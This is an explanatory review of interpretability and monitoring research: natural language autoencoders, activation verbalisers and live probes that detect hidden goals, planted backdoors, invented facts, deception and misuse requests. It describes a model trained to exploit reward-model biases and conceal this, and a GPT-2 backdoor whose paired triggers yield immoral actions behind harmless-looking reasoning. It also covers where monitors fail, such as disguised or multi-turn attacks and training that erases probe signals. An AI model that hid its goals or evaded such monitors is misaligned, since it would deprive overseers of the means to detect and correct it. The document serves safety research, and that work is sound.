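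Automated auditors also investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden goal. Researchers had trained it on invented documents about the biases of reward models, which score a model's answers during training, and then taught it to exploit those biases and hide that it was doing so. Auditors with a natural language autoencoder could discover the underlying cause of its behaviour without access to the training data. The verbaliser's texts sometimes mentioned the fictitious Oxford study described in the documents.

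The verbaliser may have succeeded by reading the hidden state or by using information in its own weights, as in the experiments by Li and colleagues. It began as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights already contained information about the invented study. Either source is enough for an auditor who only wants to uncover the secret, but explaining why the model gave a particular answer requires that information to be in the hidden state behind the answer.

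### What a good reconstruction proves

Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction shows only that a text identifies a hidden state, not that it describes the state correctly. Suppose Ana's bank attached an autoencoder to its loan model, and the verbaliser wrote "heavy debts" whenever the hidden state encoded her postcode. The reconstructor would learn to turn "heavy debts" back into the state for that postcode, so the reconstruction could be perfect even though Ana would read a false explanation of why the bank refused her loan.

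An independent version of the method shows that a text can identify a hidden state without describing it well. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that Chalnev's texts picked out the right hidden state from 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time. He took this mostly as confirmation that the round trip worked, not that the descriptions were good. Simple linear probes classified the same states better than his verbaliser did.

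Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for a private code by altering the texts before the reconstructor read them. Paraphrasing the texts, shuffling their parts or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse. These changes would break a code that depended on the choice or order of words, like the bank's "First" and "To begin with". But "heavy debts" keeps its meaning when translated into French, so the test can't detect cases where a phrase's ordinary meaning is the wrong description.

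The verbaliser also adds details that aren't in the text. Its description of a passage about Korean royal records included a reference to a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims repeated at neighbouring positions were more reliable. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even though the reconstructions improved.

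Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims by rewarding true ones in the last stage of training. When they applied the reward throughout training, the texts became vague. But a judge can only reward claims it can check against the prompt. A claim that the model is "considering" something may be as unreliable as the invented chronicle, and there is no text to check it against.

Longer training doesn't solve the problem either. Bazzani and Mossing had Qwen3-8B answer math problems immediately and checked whether the descriptions named a plausible solution method. The descriptions did so more often early in training than later, even though reconstruction continued to improve. The researchers suggest that details that help the reconstructor more may displace details useful to an auditor.

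The texts might also just repeat the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the texts sometimes quoted it word for word, though a text of under 500 tokens can't reproduce a much longer context. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) includes a better control. It tests models that were each fine-tuned to conceal one word ("moon", "ship" or "snow"), using a verbaliser trained only on the original model. The three models derived from one original received the same text, yet the verbaliser's descriptions named a different word for each. Across twelve models, the descriptions named the secret word at 14 to 27 per cent of positions.

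The verbaliser had not been trained on the models that held the secrets, so neither the prompt nor its own knowledge can explain the differences. This is the strongest evidence so far that a verbaliser's texts contain information from the hidden states. The result is consistent with *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026), which reports that an autoencoder can be reused on lightly fine-tuned versions of its model. However, a single hidden word is much simpler to report than a chain of reasoning.

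The distinction matters outside research. Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, has a section headed "Understanding what Claude thinks but doesn't say". Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator could treat these texts as testimony, or take the lack of an incriminating one as proof of innocence.

### From description to cause

Researchers can test a description by editing it and measuring how the model's output changes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The description of Opus's hidden state at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit, which Opus would normally use for the rhyme. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "habit" to "house" in the description, ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's hidden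 state. The next line then ended with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

The edit might have just made the word "mouse" more likely, so the researchers tried a case where the edited word did not appear in the answer. They asked Opus for an odd number but told it in the system prompt that even numbers earned a reward. Opus usually gave an even number. When they changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description and shifted the hidden state to match, Opus gave odd numbers more often than after a random shift. Šekrst and Geld accept that the state influences the choice but think it could represent an instruction just as well as a belief. The behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

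Shifting a model's hidden state can correct its answer for reasons unrelated to the description. The June 2026 study *Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought?* tested openly released autoencoders on models that had to answer competition problems immediately. One problem asked for the smallest n for which 2ⁿ − 1 and 2ⁿ + 1 are both composite, meaning not prime. The answer is 6, because 63 and 65 are both composite. Google's Gemma answered 561, and the description mentioned Carmichael numbers, a rare type of composite number, the smallest of which is 561. Editing the description and shifting the hidden state to match changed the answer to 6.

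Across 65 problems chosen as likely to respond, such edits corrected 11 answers, and shifts taken from unrelated problems corrected 10. Almost any disturbance seems to have worked about as well, so a corrected answer is weak evidence that the edit fixed a diagnosed error. The researchers concluded that these tools can "possibly, but definitely not reliably" reveal unwritten reasoning.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked whether descriptions help an observer predict how changing the prompt would change the model's behaviour. In one case, a short program defined a function called randomNum with the inputs "max" and "min". In 26 of 30 attempts, Gemma gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when it is 2 to 11. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", Gemma made this mistake in 1 of 30 attempts, so the misleading names were a cause.

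The researchers collected many such cases and gave another model the original exchange, a proposed edit, and access to one interpretability tool. The model predicted the edit's effect no better with natural language autoencoders, activation oracles or sparse autoencoders (which break a hidden state down into labelled features) than with the exchange alone. Both the thing the edit changed and the behaviour almost always appeared in the tools' outputs. But among the edits that changed the behaviour, the natural language autoencoders' texts included a claim that one caused the other in only 0.6 per cent of cases.

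The comparison excluded interventions, because an observer who could change the prompt would see the answer. It therefore doesn't contradict the rabbit experiment, but it does suggest that an overseer can learn little about causes by reading the texts without editing them. Bazzani and Mossing reached a similar result with misleading hints. A judge that read the descriptions had to decide whether a marked option had caused a wrong answer, and neither longer training nor better autoencoders improved its decisions. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that a hidden state may contain little information about what the model would have done under other conditions.

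### Asking the model itself

A model might also report on its own hidden states without a separate verbaliser. In 2025, Anthropic's Jack Lindsey tested this by adding the vector for a concept to a model's hidden states and asking the model about it. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' summary, models can sometimes name the concept. This shows a causal link between a state and a report about it, which the Frogger rationales lack. But recognising a strong, artificially inserted signal is easier than explaining an ordinary decision, and an overseer can't rely on reports that are only sometimes correct without knowing which ones to trust.

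Karvonen and colleagues tested self-reports about ordinary behaviour. They showed models their own earlier responses and trained them to predict whether an edit to the prompt would have changed their behaviour. The researchers found the right answers by running the edited prompts. The trained models improved on new cases, on prompts from a different source, and on questions containing the kind of hint that written reasoning often fails to mention. Training the models to explain their behaviour in their own words gave mixed results.

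Earlier training of this kind had transferred less well. Karvonen and colleagues cite a method by Hase and Potts that gained 35 percentage points on planted hints but only 2 on more general questions. They do not claim that their own models introspect, since a model could instead learn from thousands of examples which edits usually matter. To show introspection, a model would have to predict its own behaviour better than an equally capable model trained on the same records could.

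### Latent tokens and loops

Verbalisers would be most useful for models that write little or nothing, and *Building Better Activation Oracles* predicts that oracles will be particularly valuable there. Hardly anyone has tried them on such models. *Cocoracle*, a small open project by syvb, trained GPT-2 to do arithmetic with Coconut's latent tokens, then fine-tuned the same model to answer questions about its own hidden states. The developer found that the resulting oracle did not gain a deeper understanding of the reasoning process. As of November 2026, no one appears to have published a test of a natural language autoencoder on latent tokens or on a looped model.

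Extending the method to either kind of model would not be simple. The warm start pairs each hidden state with a summary of the text before it, but after six latent tokens that text is still only the question. A verbaliser trained this way could learn to describe Carmen's crosswords and sudokus without mentioning the 40 minutes stored in a latent token. In a looped model, a verbaliser might need separate training for each loop, as the Jacobian lens needed a separate fit for each loop in Ouro.

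CODI would be a good place to start, because researchers already know where it stores intermediate results in simple problems. They could train a verbaliser on its latent tokens, then replace a vector that holds 16 with one that holds 20 while leaving the question unchanged. If the description still mentioned 16, the verbaliser would be computing the value itself instead of reading it from the vector. If the description changed to 20 and the model's answer changed to match, the description would have reported a step that the model used.

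## Can probes detect a decision while it is being formed?

Natural language autoencoders are too slow to describe every step of a long run. A probe returns only a number, but it can do so for every hidden state as the model computes it. An overseer could therefore use a probe to stop a run before the model acts.

### Building a live probe

Suppose a company wants to stop its coding agent from deleting customers' data without permission. Its engineers collect hidden states from several thousand past runs and label each run by whether the agent deleted something it shouldn't have. They then choose which layer to read and when. They need to read the state before the agent sends the delete command, but when it has just finished reading its instructions, it may not have decided anything yet.

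Next, they fit the probe's weights as in the loan example. One difficulty is that each label covers a whole run, while the probe has to score every token. Two runs may begin with the same harmless steps and only one of them end in a deletion, so ordinary training would push the probe towards 50 per cent on the shared opening. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe probes for Anthropic's Claude models that avoid this by weighting the error at each token t by

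weight(t) = exp(z(t)) / Σ exp(z)

where z(t) is the probe's score before the sigmoid and the sum covers all the tokens in the run. If three tokens score −3, −3 and 4, the third gets 99.8 per cent of the weight. The harmless opening of a bad run then hardly counts, but a confident false alarm in a harmless run counts heavily.

The engineers set the threshold using runs they kept out of training. If 10 of 10,000 harmless runs score above 5, a threshold of 5 gives a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. To avoid stopping a run because of one odd token, they can use a running average that gives half its weight to the newest score. A single score of 8 then raises the average from 0 to only 4, but a second 8 in a row raises it to 6 and triggers the alarm. The company can then stop the run, ask a person to approve the next action, or pass the case to a slower check.

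### Cost, and what loops add

A probe needs little extra computation because it reads hidden states that the model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues describe a probe that reads 46 layers with vectors of 4,096 numbers. It needs one multiplication and one addition for each number, or 2 × 46 × 4,096 = 376,832 operations per token. A separate language model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, more than 20,000 times as many. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an earlier version of Anthropic's system, which relied on separate models and added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model it protected.

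In a looped model, the engineers also have to choose which pass to probe. An early pass may come before the model has used the relevant part of the prompt, even though most looped models settle on their next word early. Olszowiec and colleagues gave their models prompts that stated the answer to a question. On the first pass, no model gave that answer more attention than an even spread would have. The smaller Ouro then increased its attention to the answer 16-fold within two passes. A probe that works on one pass may also fail on another, as the Jacobian lens did across Ouro's loops.

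Loops also produce more states to store for training and later investigation. Huginn's state has 5,280 numbers, so 32 passes produce 168,960 numbers per token. At 16 bits per number, the states for a 1,000-token answer take up about 338 megabytes, compared with about 11 for the last pass alone. A live probe doesn't need this storage because it can discard each state after scoring it.

### Harmful reasoning behind a harmless answer

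*Ulterior Motives*, presented at an ICLR 2026 workshop, tests whether probes can detect harmful reasoning in latent tokens when the answer looks harmless. Its author, Sharan Ramjee, used 12,000 short social situations. In one, Mia's friends make fun of her sister, and Mia can either defend her or join in. For each situation, GPT-4o wrote a moral and an immoral line of reasoning, each with five steps.

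Ramjee then trained GPT-2 with Coconut's staged method and planted two triggers, which are special tokens at the start of the prompt. The first, the arming trigger, came with immoral reasoning in the training examples. The second, the release trigger, allowed an immoral action, but only if the arming trigger was also present. GPT-4o judged the trained model's actions on 1,000 new situations:

| Triggers in the prompt | Reasoning in training | Action in training | Moral actions in the test |
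|---|---|---|---|
| None | Moral | Moral | 94.2% |
| Arming only | Immoral | Moral | 91.7% |
| Release only | Moral | Moral | 93.8% |
| Both | Immoral | Immoral | 12.4% |

Ramjee trained a probe for each of the six latent tokens to distinguish runs with both triggers from runs with only the release trigger, where the actions usually differ. He then tested whether the probes could distinguish runs with only the arming trigger from runs with no trigger. The actions in both are nearly always moral, so a monitor that saw only the actions could hardly tell them apart.

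The probes transferred well at the first latent token, with 89.4 per cent accuracy. Accuracy fell at every later token, to 78.3 per cent at the third and 58.3 per cent at the sixth, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Ramjee describes this as "plan then suppress", in which the model considers the harmful action early and then corrects itself to give a harmless answer. He recommends that overseers monitor the early latent tokens.

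A simpler possible explanation is that the probes detected a trace of the arming trigger in the hidden states instead of immoral reasoning. The trigger appears in every run that the probes had to flag, both in training and in the test, and its trace could also fade as the model approaches its answer. A useful control would be a third trigger that has no effect on the reasoning. If a probe could detect that trigger equally well, the 89.4 per cent would be weak evidence that probes can detect harmful plans.

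It is also unclear how much the harmful actions depend on the latent tokens, because the model can still read both triggers in the prompt when it answers. When both triggers were present, the model acted morally 12.4 per cent of the time with six latent tokens and 43.7 per cent with two, which suggests that the latent tokens contribute. Activation patching would be a better test, copying latent tokens from an armed run into a run with only the release trigger. If the model then acted immorally, the copied tokens would contain something that causes the harmful action.

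When researchers plant a behaviour in a model, they know which runs should count as positive without having to interpret any vectors. They can therefore show that a probe trained on visible misbehaviour still works when the behaviour is not visible. But misbehaviour that arises by itself might not leave a similar signal, since no single token would switch it on and it might take a different form each time. Ramjee acknowledges this, and also that he tested only a very small model. *Ulterior Motives* cites a 2024 Anthropic study in which probes detected planted behaviour in ordinary language models with an AUC above 0.99. (The AUC is the chance that a probe gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) Because that behaviour was also planted, the study doesn't show whether probes would detect misbehaviour that arises by itself.

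### Right and wrong reasoning in Huginn

Du, Dong and Ning (2025), in *Latent Thinking Optimization*, studied mistakes that Huginn makes on its own rather than planted behaviour. Huginn starts from random noise, so it can reach different answers to the same question. The researchers sampled five runs for each training question, labelled each run by whether its answer was correct, and trained a small classifier on the sequence of hidden states over 32 passes. On new questions, the classifier's AUC was close to 1.0 for SVAMP word problems and about 0.8 for MBPP programming tasks.

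The classifier needed only the first few passes to do well, but it doesn't give an early warning, because it reads each pass's hidden states at every token of the answer. Huginn completes all its passes for one token before it starts the next, so the first-pass states for the whole answer exist only when the answer is almost finished.

Du and colleagues used the classifier to choose between runs. Their method, which gave the paper its title, samples several runs and accepts each with probability

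exp((r − r(max)) / β)

where r is the classifier's estimate that the run is correct, r(max) is the highest estimate in the group, and β controls how strict the choice is. If two runs score 0.9 and 0.6 and β is 0.1, the method always accepts the first and accepts the second about 5 per cent of the time. With β at 1, it accepts the second about 74 per cent of the time. As β approaches zero, only the highest-scoring run survives. Du and colleagues warn against this, because the run with the highest score may be one that the classifier has misjudged.

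The method raised Huginn's accuracy on GSM8K from 32.6 to 38.5 per cent, while a majority vote among the runs gave only 33.3. On SVAMP, where the classifier's AUC was nearly perfect, accuracy rose only from 51.7 to 53.8 per cent. Perhaps the gain was small because the runs for most questions were all correct or all wrong, so the classifier rarely had a correct run to choose over a wrong one. In that case, much of the AUC would come from telling easy questions from hard ones, which is useful for deciding when to distrust an answer but doesn't identify what went wrong in a particular run.

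### Lies and invented facts

Researchers have tested probes more thoroughly on ordinary language models. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations while a model writes. They used Claude with web search to label about 25,000 responses. The probes read hidden states about 95 per cent of the way through each model's layers.

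In long answers by Llama-3.3-70B, a linear probe detected invented items with an AUC of 0.87. A version that also made small changes to the model's weights reached 0.90, compared with 0.71 for a method that samples several answers and measures how much their meanings vary. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the genuine items, the better probe detected 72 per cent of the invented ones.

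The labels contain errors. When Obeso and colleagues planted mistakes in passages from Wikipedia, their labelling system found 80.6 per cent of them and wrongly marked 15.8 per cent of the unchanged items. It also treated items as invented when its search found too little information about them, so the probes may have learned to flag facts that are true but obscure.

A probe built on one model also worked almost as well on text written by other models, with an AUC typically 0.02 to 0.04 lower. One labelled dataset can therefore serve several models. But the result also means that the probe partly detects doubtful statements in text, whoever wrote them. A flagged statement therefore doesn't show that the model that wrote it had an internal signal that it was making something up.

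Obeso and colleagues also stopped the model whenever the probe's score for any token passed a threshold, and had it say it didn't know. Without this intervention, Llama attempted about 80 per cent of a set of short factual questions and got fewer than 30 per cent of those right. Stopping the model made the remaining answers more accurate, but meaningfully reducing invented facts meant losing about half of the correct answers. The researchers consider their probes too unreliable for production.

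Probes for deception depend heavily on their training examples. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in 2025 that linear probes can detect deceptive intent in hidden states. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, tested such probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. With standard training data, the probes were fragile and seemed to get worse as the models got larger. When Kumar added more varied styles to the training data, average AUC on styles the probes had not seen rose to between 0.979 and 0.983 in both the 4-billion and the 27-billion model. The apparent effect of size therefore came from narrow training data. However, the unseen styles still contained familiar kinds of lies, so the result doesn't show that a probe would recognise a kind of deception missing from its training data.

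### Probes in Gemini and Claude

Google and Anthropic have built probes for their commercial models, mainly to catch people who want help with cyberattacks or dangerous weapons. This is easier than detecting a model's own plans, because experts can read a request and label it as harmful or not.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes that Google DeepMind developed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash as it processes the user's prompt. To set the threshold, the researchers weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because nearly all traffic is harmless. They weighted false alarms on legitimate security questions, which closely resemble attacks, less heavily than missed attacks.

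The main problem was that probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones. An ordinary linear probe averages its scores over the whole prompt. If ten harmful tokens score 8 and the other 9,990 score −1, the average is about −0.99, and the attack disappears. Taking the highest score solves this but gives every extra token a chance to cause a false alarm, and one such probe flagged 44 per cent of long, harmless prompts. Kramár and colleagues chose a probe that takes a weighted average over every stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest result. They compared it with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself acting as the monitor:

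| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Attacks over several turns missed | Disguised attacks missed | False alarms on long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe with averaging | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% | 0.5% |
| Chosen probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% | 0.7% |

With the new design, the probe was about as good as Flash on short attacks and better on long ones, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. It did much worse on attacks spread over several turns and on those that Gemini had disguised as stories. A linear probe missed almost every long attack, but it would have seemed acceptable if tested only on short prompts.

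Kramár and colleagues then combined the two monitors, using the probe alone when its score was very low or very high and passing the cases in between to Flash. One such combination made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars are wide. Google has since put misuse probes based on this work into public versions of Gemini. The researchers tested the monitors only on prompts, so their results don't show whether a probe can detect a decision partway through a run.

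Anthropic's probe runs while the model writes. It reads every layer of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and sends suspicious exchanges to a second classifier, which is a separate language model. The final score weights the probe at 55 per cent and the classifier at 45 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues tested the system on real traffic for a month from December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5 per cent of exchanges to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05 per cent for refusal.

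People paid to break the system made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one serious weakness, but no method that got detailed answers to all eight test questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This is the best evidence that probes can be part of a working defence, though it comes from the company that built the system. The test covered the probe and the second classifier together, not the probe alone.

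### A hundred bad runs in a million

Even a very accurate probe produces mostly false alerts when the behaviour it is meant to detect is rare. Suppose a model completes a million runs, 100 of them bad, and a probe detects 99 per cent of the bad runs and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. It flags 99 bad runs and 9,999 harmless ones, so only about 1 per cent of its 10,098 alerts are real.

The engineers would have to reduce the false-alarm rate to about 1 in 10,000 for half the alerts to be real. The first-token probe in *Ulterior Motives* has an accuracy of 89.4 per cent, which suggests a false-alarm rate of around 10 per cent. That rate would produce about 100,000 false alerts in a million runs.

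At the same false-alarm rate, a larger share of a probe's flags are right when errors are common. Suppose a long text contains 1,000 names and dates, 200 of them invented, and a probe catches 70 per cent of the invented ones while wrongly flagging 10 per cent of the rest. It flags 140 invented items and 80 genuine ones, so 64 per cent of its flags are right. The AUC is the same in both situations because it doesn't depend on how common the errors are, so a company can't work out from a high AUC alone how many alerts its staff will have to check.

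A second check can help a great deal, as in the Gemini and Claude systems. If it also detects 99 per cent of bad runs and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones, and its mistakes are unrelated to the probe's, it leaves 98 real alerts and about 100 false ones. But if it wrongly flags 20 per cent of the probe's false alerts, about 2,000 remain and fewer than 5 per cent of alerts are real. Two monitors are therefore most useful when they make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's scores agreed less with a separate classifier's scores than the scores of two separate classifiers agreed with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers.

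### What a second check can't fix

A probe is also harder to train and test when the misbehaviour is rare. With 100 bad runs in a million, the company with the coding agent would have few real examples, so it would probably plant the behaviour or have a model write examples. The probe would then learn to recognise those examples. If everyone involved overlooked the same kind of misbehaviour, several probes trained on the same data could all miss it. Varied training data reduce the problem, as they did for Kumar, but the engineers can include only the variations they think of.

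If a company trains a model against a probe, the training can remove the signal the probe detects and leave the behaviour in place. As a precaution, the company can keep some probes only for checking, and not use them to train the model or to choose between versions of it. These held-out probes offer more protection if they use different examples and layers, since near-copies of the training probe would probably fail along with it.

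An alert also comes with no explanation. A score of 0.93 from the coding agent's probe means that the agent's hidden state resembles those from past runs that ended in deletions. The score doesn't show which data the agent might delete or whether it has misread an instruction. An intervention could show whether the model uses the information the probe detects, but someone would still have to find out what led to it.

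A reviewer can start by reading the agent's reasoning if it is in words, although the text may leave out the cause. If the reasoning is in latent tokens, the reviewer needs vocabulary projection, patching or a verbaliser, which take longer and have mostly been tested on problems with known answers. The company could instead stop the run and give the task to a model that writes out its steps. That might prevent the deletion but wouldn't explain what the first model was about to do.
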